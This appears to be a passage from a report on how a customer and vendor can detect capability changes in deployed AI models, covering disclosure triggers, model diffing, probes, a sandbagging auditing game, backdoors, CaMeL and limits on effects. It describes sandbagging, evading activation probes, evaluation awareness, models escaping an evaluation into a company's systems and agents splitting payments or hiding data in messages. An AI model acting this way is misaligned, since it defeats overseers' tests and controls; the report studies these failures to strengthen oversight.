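Unlike the other triggers, a fixed date does not require anyone to notice a change first, but it can delay re-evaluation. If an improvement is equally likely to arrive at any time, a six-month schedule leaves it unexamined for three months on average.

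### Capability, drift and component triggers

Most of these rules depend on words such as "material" or "substantial" that someone has to interpret. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers, each with its own consequence:

- A capability trigger applies when scores on a set of benchmarks move by more than a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, or a dangerous capability appears for the first time. The provider must then evaluate the model again in full.
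- A drift trigger applies when replies to a large set of fixed prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount. The provider must then update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a system prompt, safety filter, data source, routing rule, tool, inference budget or tokenizer (the software that converts between text and tokens). The provider must then log and disclose the change within a set time.

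The component trigger is the most useful for gains that come from outside the model. A provider knows when it has raised an inference budget or added a tool, so it can report the change without measuring anything. Surprisingly, the list of components omits the weights. A new version that stayed below the capability and drift thresholds would apparently require no disclosure, even though the provider would know it had replaced the model. Adding the weights to the list would cover the insurer's case directly.

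The other two triggers require thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. A lower threshold would need more test questions, while a higher one would allow larger gains without triggering a re-evaluation.

Providers could also game a threshold by tuning a model to the reference tests while its behaviour changes elsewhere, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge. They suggest rotating the tests or giving private ones to trusted outsiders, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it. Rotating the tests makes it harder to compare successive versions on the same questions.

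A company could stay below a threshold without any tuning by releasing its improvements gradually. If the threshold is 5 points and the company compares each version only with the previous one, ten updates that each add 2 points would raise the score by 20 without triggering an evaluation. If the company instead compared each version with the last fully evaluated one, the third update would trigger an evaluation.

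Component triggers have no numerical threshold to game, but they could produce too many notices. A vendor that edits its system prompt every week would send the insurer about fifty notices a year, most of them irrelevant to false claims. Companies would probably also object to the extra cost and exposure to audits. Abraham and Bucknall note that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already follow formal rules for reporting changes, though they do not claim that the risks are the same.

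They also propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. The EU Code already gives similar protection to independent external evaluators who follow certain rules. Companies that sign the Code may not retaliate against these evaluators and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This protection does not cover ordinary customers such as the insurer.

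### The customer's own approval

The insurer also needs a rule for reopening its own approval. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach argues that a supplier's routine update can change a system without prompting a review, because the formal process still refers to the original authorisation. Erpenbach recommends that boards treat material model updates, changes of supplier and new integrations as events that may reopen an approval, and regularly check whether the system still has the role they approved. The post offers no data, but the insurer's memo fits its description.

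The insurer could request a snapshot, record its name in the memo and make the approval expire when the vendor retires that snapshot. Its contract could require notice of any change to the weights, filters or hidden instructions. If the vendor refuses, the insurer can use the nightly comparison of replies to detect drift, and run the false-claim test whenever the comparison raises an alarm.

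## Monitoring the model itself: internals, weights and training access

The insurer can compare only replies, but the vendor holds the weights of both the old model and the new one. It can compare the two networks directly, train copies of them and examine versions saved partway through training. The case for monitoring at this level has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's weights and activations contain information that its outputs on ordinary traffic lack.
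2. Some of that information shows what the model can do.
3. Overseers can read it before anyone uses the ability.
4. Monitoring the model itself can therefore reveal capability changes that the layers above it miss.

Researchers have good evidence that a model's internals contain extra information, and that researchers can sometimes read it before the behaviour appears. They have much less evidence that this information shows capability.

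### Information that outputs lack

The claim about extra information is partly true by definition. The weights and the rule for picking tokens determine every reply the model could give, including those that never appear in a log. In practice, this helps only if someone can extract that information from the weights.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for differences between models using only their replies. They sent 1,000 prompts from real users to both models, had a language model list the differences between each pair of replies, and grouped similar differences into general statements. Researchers had fine-tuned one of the models to assume that its user is a woman. The method missed this assumption because the model never expressed it in its replies to those prompts, and found only side effects of the training, such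 as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

Better evidence comes from work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. In half of their 12 settings, they also trained the model to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent. In those settings, comparing outputs on ordinary text revealed little. The best method for comparing weights, which produces a ranked list of words, still placed a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

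That score is useful for comparing methods, but it is not a working detector because an auditor would not know in advance which word to look for. It still shows that weights can contain readable evidence of a behaviour that ordinary outputs hardly reveal. It also supports the claim about timing, because the researchers found the word without triggering the behaviour.

### How model diffing works

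Model diffing means comparing two models' weights, activations or output probabilities to find what changed between them. The simplest version compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before software converts them into probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this in four steps:

1. Feed the same ordinary web text to the original model and the fine-tuned one.
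2. At each point x in the text, subtract the original's logit for every token v from the fine-tuned model's: Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_new(x) − ℓᵛ_old(x).
3. Note the tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears on these lists, and give the most frequent ones to an analyst.

If the training data was about baking, the logit for "cake" might rise from 1.2 to 3.0 in a sentence about trains. The word would still be far too unlikely to appear in a reply, but it will top the count if its logit rises in almost every context. In models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. The method needs scores for the whole vocabulary, so an API that returns only the 20 most likely tokens would usually omit the relevant ones.

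A second approach compares the two models' activations. The Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested alongside their own, averages the difference in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text. Applying the model's output layer to that average produces a ranked list of tokens. Researchers can also steer the model by adding the average to its activations as it runs, and see how its replies change. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method for putting such differences into words and tests it on planted behaviours using only neutral prompts.

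To compare weights, an analyst subtracts the old matrices from the new ones, finds the few directions in which the change is largest (the top singular vectors of the difference), and translates them into tokens.

Crosscoders are more elaborate. They describe both models' activations using one shared dictionary of features, where a feature is a pattern of activation that ideally corresponds to a single idea:

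1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations, a and b, at one layer.
2. Train an encoder to represent each pair as a code z, in which only a few of the dictionary's many features are active.
3. Train a separate decoder for each model to rebuild its activations from the code: â = W_A z and b̂ = W_B z.
4. For each feature i, compare the lengths of its entries in the two decoders: Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).
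5. Examine the features with extreme values of R by reading the text that activates them and steering the models with them.

An R of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. If the lengths are 3 and 1, R is 0.75, so model A relies on it more. Values close to 1 or 0 suggest that only one model uses it.

Standard crosscoders tend to miss small changes, because features common to both models help to rebuild far more of the text. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a penalty for failing to explain the difference between the two models:

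L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (W_B − W_A)z‖²

Researchers tested the method on ten models that had been trained to have an odd belief or behaviour. It found features that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten, compared with six for the best older crosscoder.

### Comparisons that should find nothing

Kassem and colleagues tested whether a method built to find small differences might also report ones that don't exist by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Among the features that the method reserves for differences, R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a consistent effect when used for steering.

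This null test is reassuring but easy to pass, because identical copies of a model produce identical activations on the same text, leaving no differences for the method to misinterpret. Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a "false positive" whenever a method fails to find a planted behaviour, which most people would call a miss. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the method would flag a harmless update.

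A harder test uses a harmless update as the comparison. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one, the method ranked the trigger near the top of its list for the backdoored model, but ranked it just as high for a control. The method had found what the model learned to read during training rather than a hidden behaviour.

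The dictionary itself can cause errors. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a pattern that researchers had attributed to real differences between models also appeared in a toy example with one choice of sizes and disappeared with another, so it may come partly from how the dictionary learns. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two networks of different designs and found that the standard crosscoder overestimated how much they had in common.

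### Quirks and capabilities

The methods have found many real differences, but few of them concern what a model can do:

| Study | Models compared | Main differences found |
|---|---|---|
| Kempf and colleagues | Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables, headings and mathematical notation |
| Kempf and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, much shorter replies |
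| Kassem and colleagues | Ten small models before and after narrow fine-tuning | Planted false beliefs, preferences and harmful tendencies |
| Kocher and colleagues | Various models before and after fine-tuning | Planted topics and biases |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B before and after planting backdoors | Words naming the hidden behaviour |

The Gemini comparison is closest to the insurer's case because it involves two real versions of a commercial product. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by counting that the share of replies containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. This shows how easily changes in style can dominate a comparison, although their method used only replies and not the model's internals.

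Subtracting one set of weights from the other is impossible if the vendor has moved to an entirely new network. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapted crosscoders for this case by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in Qwen that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for claims of American superiority. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that makes the model refuse requests for copyrighted text, a difference they had not known about.

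The copyright feature illustrates the difference between willingness and ability. When Jiralerspong and Bricken turned the feature down, the model stopped refusing but usually invented text instead of reproducing the work. The feature controlled the refusal but did not show whether the model could recite the original. They also warn that a feature found in only one model is just a difference in representation. Llama may understand the Party's positions well without a feature like Qwen's.

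Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning often activates something the model already had, which in Li and Liu's terms is elicitation rather than creation. One of the ten models in Kassem and colleagues' study had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim but agreed with it when the researchers steered the model with the feature they had found. Kocher and colleagues also hypothesise that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing behaviours, because it uses a small fraction of the compute of pre-training.

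The choice of experiments partly explains the lack of capability findings. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a method, and a topic or a false belief is easy to plant. A more direct test would train one model in a skill it previously lacked, such as reconciling a set of invoices, and train a control on the same documents without teaching it the skill. Distinguishing the two models through model diffing would support the claim that internals reveal ability. If the method identified only "invoices" in both, it would have detected the subject of the training but not the new skill.

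Even that weaker result could be useful, because a list of topics on which two versions differ would suggest which untested abilities to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken present their method as a screening tool to use before proper tests. They also suggest that it could, hypothetically, have flagged the sycophancy in GPT-4o's 2025 update.

Screening still takes considerable work. Their dictionary had 131,072 features, so reserving 5% leaves at least 6,500 candidates, and they report that most features exclusive to one model did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They used automatic descriptions to pick out concerning-looking features, so an ability with an innocuous description would probably have been missed. The broad feature for Party positions appeared in every training run, but some narrower ones did not.

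### The sandbagging auditing game

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability on evaluations. Behavioural tests are weakest at detecting sandbagging, so access to internals should help most there.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers check that the ability was still there. The other three were harmless, though two of those had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models.

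The blue team had the weights of all five models throughout. In the first phase, which lasted 160 person-hours, it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, which lasted 80, it could also train the models. To be right, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger and 50% or less for a harmless model:

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate without training | Estimate with training |
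|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one set of hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Its percentages may overstate how confident it was, since the scoring rule rewarded confident answers.

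Expectations can mislead an auditor, as they did with Yew. Yew was the small model that the team already used as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected more from it because it appeared larger, so its ordinary weakness looked like concealment.

Transcripts did not help with Cedar, because the red team had trained it to copy a real weaker model's answers. Probes did better, giving Cedar clearly elevated scores on many tasks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, and these had been trained to distinguish activations from a model told to be honest from those of a model told to be dishonest. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and Oak's final-layer probe produced a pattern nobody could interpret. The auditors had good reason to doubt the probes and gave them little weight, which was a mistake in Cedar's case.

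Training was the most effective method. The team trained each model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task correctly, then measured the change in score. The training restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try it on the hacking tasks, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

Some harmless models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain, which makes any model more likely to appear to improve. In noughts and crosses, most models became nearly perfect after one demonstration, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by copying the game. The size of a gain also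 does not measure how much a model was hiding, since Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password.

For an overseer who wants to know what a model can do, these false alarms matter less than they did in the game. If one worked example raises the assistant's score on false claims by 35 points, the insurer should plan for the higher score whether or not the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that, for now, developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging rather than rely on methods to detect it.

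The game was harder than a developer's task in one respect, because its rules barred the blue team from model diffing, which compares a model with the one it came from. A vendor checking its own update has the earlier version and can do this. The game may have been too easy in another respect, since abilities hidden behind a planted password may be easier to elicit than abilities a model has developed its own reasons to conceal. It also involved one blue team and only ten models, counting a practice round, which is too few to give a reliable detection rate.

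### Probes and elicitation since the game

Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, tested probes against a control that the game lacked. They trained small models to fail school mathematics problems whenever the prompt announced an audit. A probe trained to distinguish one such model from the original also distinguished a retrained version of it perfectly. But the same probe flagged at least 99% of examples from two harmless fine-tuned models. It was detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging, so it would be useless to a vendor that fine-tunes its model in every update.

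Training the probe against a harmless model with a matching training history solved the problem within a single training run, but the fix seldom carried over to new runs. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe should pass on at least four of five held-out runs. It passed on one, or on two when they used three kinds of harmless model. A text-based audit that first worked well also failed once they retrained the model to avoid it, so an audit that works on a fixed model may not work on one that adapts. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites similar evidence that probes vary between models and transfer poorly between kinds of deception.

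The elicitation check failed too. Soopal and colleagues trained the suspect model on 50 correct solutions, but its accuracy under audit fell from 4% to 1% instead of recovering. Those solutions did not include the audit notice, so the training may have reinforced the model's existing behavior outside audits. By contrast, Taylor and colleagues' blue team trained its model on the kind of task on which that model was underperforming.

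Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, restored hidden ability without any training. For each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, they averaged the activations when the model answered honestly and when it held back. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the activations at each layer. They then ran the model in its sandbagging state and, at a single layer, reset its position along that direction to the honest value. They measured recovery as:

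R = (accuracy after the edit − accuracy when sandbagging) / (honest accuracy − accuracy when sandbagging)

Recovery, R, is the share of the score lost to sandbagging that the edit restores. If a model scores 90% when honest, 10% when sandbagging and 86% after the edit, R is 76/80, or 95%. The edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The edit must come after the layers that register the decision to sandbag and before the layer that determines the answer.

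This is the best evidence in these studies that activations can show something about capability, because the edit brought out answers the model was withholding. But the method needs examples of the model answering honestly, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may be unable to collect. It also failed at every layer when the researchers scrambled the activations with a more thorough kind of training. A second method worked on those models, but it requires the password.

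### Evaluation awareness

A model without a planted password can sandbag only if it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The model also needs a reason to do badly and the skill to do so convincingly.

The evidence is stronger for some of these requirements than for others. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that frontier models can recognise evaluations and behave differently in them, and that models can adjust their performance to resemble weaker systems. Cedar imitated a weaker model convincingly, but the red team had trained it directly to do so. Evidence that models would choose to underperform for reasons of their own comes mainly from contrived scenarios. Taylor and colleagues think even basic monitoring would probably catch current models.

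A model that pursues a high score may even do the opposite of sandbagging. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that the models did so to get a higher score. The incident is evidence of disregard for limits, but not of sandbagging.

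Access to internals gives a developer some means of studying evaluation-aware behaviour. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing to track how such behaviour emerged while it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Bricken works at Anthropic.) Tan and colleagues' method might also apply, because one of their models had learned to answer wrongly whenever a prompt looked like an evaluation. An auditor who suspected a model of doing this could write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they resemble a test, and treat the model's answers to the ordinary ones as honest. That would work only if the auditor correctly guessed which features of a prompt the model treats as signs of a test.

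### Checkpoints during training

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a developer saves during training. Successive checkpoints are well suited to model diffing because they share an architecture and differ by a known amount of training. The developer can also run both checkpoints on the same tasks, as many times as it likes, and discover a new ability before staff or customers start using the finished model.

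*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes one such monitor. At each checkpoint, it averages the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts, measures how far they have moved from the starting point, and uses a statistical model to predict how often the fine-tuned model will give misaligned answers. The researchers needed 100 to 160 checkpoints to calibrate the predictions. The method predicts a disposition, but a developer could try using the same design to predict scores on a capability test.

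Compute limits how often a developer can run the more demanding methods. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens to train a crosscoder for one pair of small models. Repeating that at 100 checkpoints would take 20 billion tokens. Comparing logits takes much less compute because it doesn't require a new dictionary, so a developer could do it at every checkpoint and train crosscoders only for the few where something unexpected appears.

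Developers also have to keep the monitor separate from training. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier research has shown that training can teach a model to evade detectors that read its activations. If a developer rewards the model for low probe readings, a low reading may mean only that the model has learned to evade the probe.

### Access for outsiders

Most of these methods require access that customers do not have:

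| Method | What the tester needs | Can the insurer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | Ordinary use of both versions | Yes, if it saved the old replies |
| Comparing logits | Scores for the whole vocabulary from both versions | No |
| Probes, activation differences and crosscoders | Activations | No |
| Comparing weights | Both sets of weights | No |
| Training on one demonstration | Permission to fine-tune the model | Only if the vendor sells fine-tuning and accepts the example |

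With an open-weight model, the insurer could use all of them or hire someone who can. It would also control when its model changes.

For closed models, the insurer depends on embedded evaluators, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host. The auditing game suggests that the details of their access matter as much as its depth. The blue team had the models' full weights but was still wrong about most of them, partly because it could not compare them with earlier versions and ran out of time. Embedded evaluators would need both the previous and new versions, permission to train both, and enough time to check their results against harmless updates.

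Model diffing could also worsen the dispute over what these evaluators may publish, because it can reveal how a developer trained its model. When Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens that had become more likely in one fine-tuned model, one group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of documents in the model's training data. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold such raw results. As a compromise, evaluators could publish the tests that the comparison led them to run, along with the scores, but leave out the lists of tokens.

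### Undetectable backdoors

Even complete access cannot guarantee that an auditor will find everything. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors can in principle be undetectable. The best-known proofs are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir.

The first result concerns auditors who can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. A dishonest trainer can add a hidden check for a digital signature to a classifier, so that anyone with the secret key can change its answer by slightly altering an input. Finding such an input without the key would be about as hard as forging a signature. An auditor with the weights might still notice the check.

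The second result covers auditors who have the weights and the training data. For certain simple networks, the trainer can draw the initial random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. If some mathematical problems used in cryptography are as hard as experts believe, no efficient procedure can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one. Its weights would differ from those of an honestly trained network, but two honestly trained networks would also differ if they started from different random numbers.

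These proofs rule out a general guarantee, but they have little relevance to the insurer's problem. The second covers models much simpler than today's language models, and both assume a trainer who sets out to deceive, not a vendor making a routine upgrade.

The tools are immature, which is a more immediate limit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. They think it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Most of the experiments above used models with fewer than 10 billion weights and behaviours that researchers had planted.

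### Changes above the weights

Better tools would still miss any gain that comes from outside the network, such as a higher step limit or a better scaffold, because the weights stay identical. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives zero, and the logits on any text stay the same apart from small numerical variation. A crosscoder would give R values that are all close to 0.5, as in Kassem and colleagues' null test.

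Probes that read activations during live use are a partial exception, because a new tool or data source changes the text the model processes. They might detect, for example, that the assistant has begun to work with fraud files. But only the vendor can run them on a closed model, and the vendor may not know which tools its customers have connected or what those customers approved the assistant to do.

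## Controls meant to hold whatever the model can do

The insurer cannot inspect the vendor's weights, but it decides which systems its assistant can reach and what the assistant may do there. It could therefore limit the harm any model in that position could cause, instead of trying to find out what the current model can do. If the limits hold for every possible model, the insurer doesn't need to know when the vendor switches models.

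The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion article, argues that organisations should treat the model as an untrusted component. The model only proposes an action, such as sending a message. A small policy engine outside the model compares the proposal with the organisation's policy and with the permissions granted for the task. A separate component then carries out the action or refuses it, and a log records the decision. In the article's words, "The guarantee lives in the architecture, not the weights." Applied to capability changes, the argument runs:

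1. Every effect that the system has on the world passes through the control.
2. The control allows only effects in a set P, whichever model proposes them.
3. Every effect in P is acceptable, and so is every combination of them.
4. No change of model can therefore cause an unacceptable effect, so nobody needs to detect the change.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first two are engineering problems, which people can often solve. The third is harder, because an assistant needs fairly broad permissions to be useful.

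### Three requirements

The idea comes from computer security. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, the component that decides whether a program may use a resource. It has to meet three conditions, which a £500 cap on the assistant's payments can illustrate:

- Every action passes through it. The cap fails if the assistant can also email an accounts clerk who pays whatever the email requests.
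- The model cannot alter it. The cap fails if the assistant can edit the settings file that contains the figure.
- It is simple enough to verify completely. An engineer can check a line of code that compares two amounts, but nobody can check how a model judge would answer every possible request.

A control can fail to meet these conditions without its designers noticing. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe their safety layer, which was meant to screen every action of a simulated robot. The code that trained the robot's skills never called it. During evaluation, a programming error made it check a point in space that the robot's arm never occupied.

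Once the layer had the arm's real position, it removed 98% to 100% of safety violations on five one-armed tasks, mostly by replacing the robot's actions with no action at all, because a forbidden zone lay across the middle of the workspace. The robot completed no tasks with the layer on, though it had also completed none of these five with it off. On a two-armed task, the layer monitored only one arm, and violations fell from 6,099 with it off to 3,973 with it on.

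A control that blocked everything would make any model safe, so a count of violations is weak evidence of whether a control is usable. In their original test, Qin and colleagues recorded violations but not completed tasks, and the governance layer scored almost perfectly.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is the example that The Next Web gives of a control that works even when the model is vulnerable. It defends agents against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions and the agent follows them. It works in four steps:

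1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but no outside documents, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the documents and extracts the data that the plan needs.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its source and the people allowed to read it.
4. Before a tool runs, a security policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

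CaMeL's designers call these tags "capabilities", an old term in computer security that has nothing to do with how able a model is.

Willison explains why the tags are necessary. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Because the privileged model never reads the notes, an attacker who has edited them cannot add a step to the plan, but can replace Bob's address with their own and receive the document. With tags, the interpreter has a record that the address came from the notes, so a policy can block sending a confidential document there.

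The guarantee about steps is strong. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), only tool calls that the system planned without knowledge of outside data can run, provided that the quarantined model does not control part of the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a matching guarantee about data, using a formal language that can represent CaMeL. Let u and u′ be any two versions of the untrusted text, and let v be a value that the policy check accepts as trusted. Then:

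v(u) = v(u′)

An attacker can therefore write anything in the notes without affecting a trusted value. Neither guarantee depends on how capable the quarantined model is, so a vendor could replace that model overnight without weakening either one. In this respect, CaMeL supports the opposing view.

The software falls short of the formal version. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, discusses two flaws first described in *The LLMbda Calculus*. CaMeL's retry loop can leak information, and its interpreter can miss an indirect dependency. For example, a plan might set "urgent" to false and change it to true only if a document says so. If the document doesn't, the interpreter skips the line that changes it, and "urgent" keeps its trusted tag even though its value depended on the document.

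Better software could fix those flaws, but CaMeL also leaves out several things by design:

- The guarantee about steps does not protect the data. The operator has to write policies for that, and they are only as good as the operator's list of what could go wrong.
- Untrusted text can influence which branch of an approved plan runs, even though it cannot add a new branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this branch steering and allows it.
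- Policies apply to the tool call in hand. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL has no language for stating rules about a whole run, such as a maximum number of payments on one claim.
- CaMeL controls the use of tools, and a harmful reply may need none.

The last gap matters most to the insurer. The insurer could treat customers' messages as untrusted data, which would stop a message from triggering an unplanned payment. But if the plan includes writing a reply to the customer, the quarantined model could still put a convincing forged invoice in that reply.

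*Can CaMeLs Talk?* warns that this approach's guarantees about information depend on confining the agents. Classical confinement methods list the hidden channels through which a program could leak data and then reduce their capacity. These methods may be insufficient for agents that act more strategically and communicate in more complex ways. For instance, an agent might encode a customer's details in the wording of a permitted message.

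### Limits on effects and limits that assume a level of ability

The £500 cap on a single payment holds for any model, as long as the cap meets Anderson's three conditions. The insurer introduced it to prevent large claims from being paid without a claims handler. But a model can comply with the cap and still pay a £5,000 claim by splitting it into ten payments of £500. If the old assistant could not plan such a sequence, nobody would have seen a need for a rule limiting the total paid on a claim. The insurer's protection against large losses therefore depended on the model being unable to combine permitted payments.

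A limit on effects keeps results within acceptable bounds even if a skilled adversary chooses every permitted action. Other limits work only while the model lacks some ability, such as planning a sequence of actions, persuading an approver or finding a flaw in the control's software. To tell which kind it has, the insurer can imagine a patient, expert fraudster with the assistant's permissions. If the worst result is still acceptable, the insurer does not need to detect capability changes for that risk.

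| Control | What the insurer assumes the model cannot do | Effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| £500 cap, to limit each payment | Nothing | None |
| £500 cap, to prevent large losses | Split a large payment into small ones | The losses can occur |
| Cap on the total paid each day | Nothing | None |
| Handler approves each draft | Write a bad decision that looks sound | The handler approves more bad decisions |
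| Assistant may read fraud files and write free text | Pass on their lessons in ordinary-looking advice | Customers may learn how to avoid detection |
| Assistant may send only 20 approved letters | Nothing | None, unless a letter is itself harmful |

Adding layers would not help if they all assume the same lack of ability, since one improvement could defeat them together.

A daily total limits the insurer's overall loss, which the payment cap does not. Suppose the insurer allows £20,000 a day and would take 30 days to notice a fraud. The most it can lose is 30 × £20,000 = £600,000, whichever model is running. If it can afford to lose only £50,000, the daily total has to fall to about £1,667, which allows three payments of £500. An insurer with hundreds of small claims a day would find such an assistant nearly useless. It would probably keep the higher total, relying on its expectation that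 the model will not misuse it.

Text is harder to control this way. If the assistant could send only approved letters, with blanks that the claims database fills in, it could not supply forged invoices, but it also could not answer unusual questions. No rule simple enough to verify completely can separate a helpful explanation of what an invoice should contain from help with forging one. To prevent harm from what a reply says, the insurer has to choose between severe restrictions and filters designed for a particular level of model ability.

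Even a well-designed limit runs on software, and a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities may be able to get around it. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' systems, which is evidence that containment can rest on outdated assumptions. The requirement for simplicity addresses this risk, because engineers can find and remove a larger share of the flaws in a small control than in a large one.

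### Gates for new versions

A less demanding design lets the operator rely on what the current model can do, but requires each new version to pass a gate before it becomes active. *Governed Capability Evolution* tests such a gate on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. The gate applies four checks to a new version of a skill:

- Interface: can the rest of the system still call it correctly?
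- Policy: do the existing rules cover what it may do?
- Behaviour: does it cause more retries, anomalies or rule violations than the old version?
- Recovery: can the system still stop it safely and restore the old version?

A version that passes is tested in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It then enters shadow deployment, where it receives the same live inputs as the old version but does not control the robot. Once the new version is active, a monitor can trigger a return to the old one.

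One hypothetical upgrade in the paper shows why checking individual actions is not enough. A new grasping skill succeeds more often, but it uses 40% more force and skips an optional alignment check. Each grasp stays within the force limit, so a rule that checks actions one at a time would not block any of them. But the rate of anomalies rises from 5% to 18%, and the recovery procedure no longer works properly because it relied on the alignment check. Comparing the two versions would reveal both problems.

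In the first experiment, researchers submitted 18 harmless upgrades and 24 deliberately faulty ones. The initial checks blocked 18 of the faulty upgrades and none of the harmless ones. The paper reports that later stages caught the other six, which were borderline cases. Loosening the thresholds by 10% halved the detection rate to 37.5%, and tightening them by 10% raised it to 100%.

The main experiment compared three strategies over six rounds of upgrades, repeated with 15 random seeds. The table gives averages for the final round.

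| Strategy | Tasks completed | Activated upgrades that led to unsafe behaviour | Runs with a policy violation or near-violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Activate every upgrade at once | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Use the gate | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The safety benefit is statistically significant, but the claim that the gate preserves most of the benefit of upgrading is not well supported. Immediate activation raised the success rate by 7.4 points and the gate raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.094).

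Shadow deployment caught regressions that the sandbox had missed, and these made up 40% of all regressions found before activation. When conditions changed after activation, restoring the old version worked in about 80% of cases.

These figures come from a simulator, and the researchers designed the faults around the four checks, which probably made them easier to detect. They also list five ways in which the gate itself can fail:

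- The checks may omit an assumption that matters.
- A new version may behave differently in use than it did in tests.
- Someone may set the thresholds or rules badly.
- The monitor may miss subtle or delayed problems.
- The system may be unable to restore the old version. For a customer that rents its model, this could happen because the vendor has retired it.

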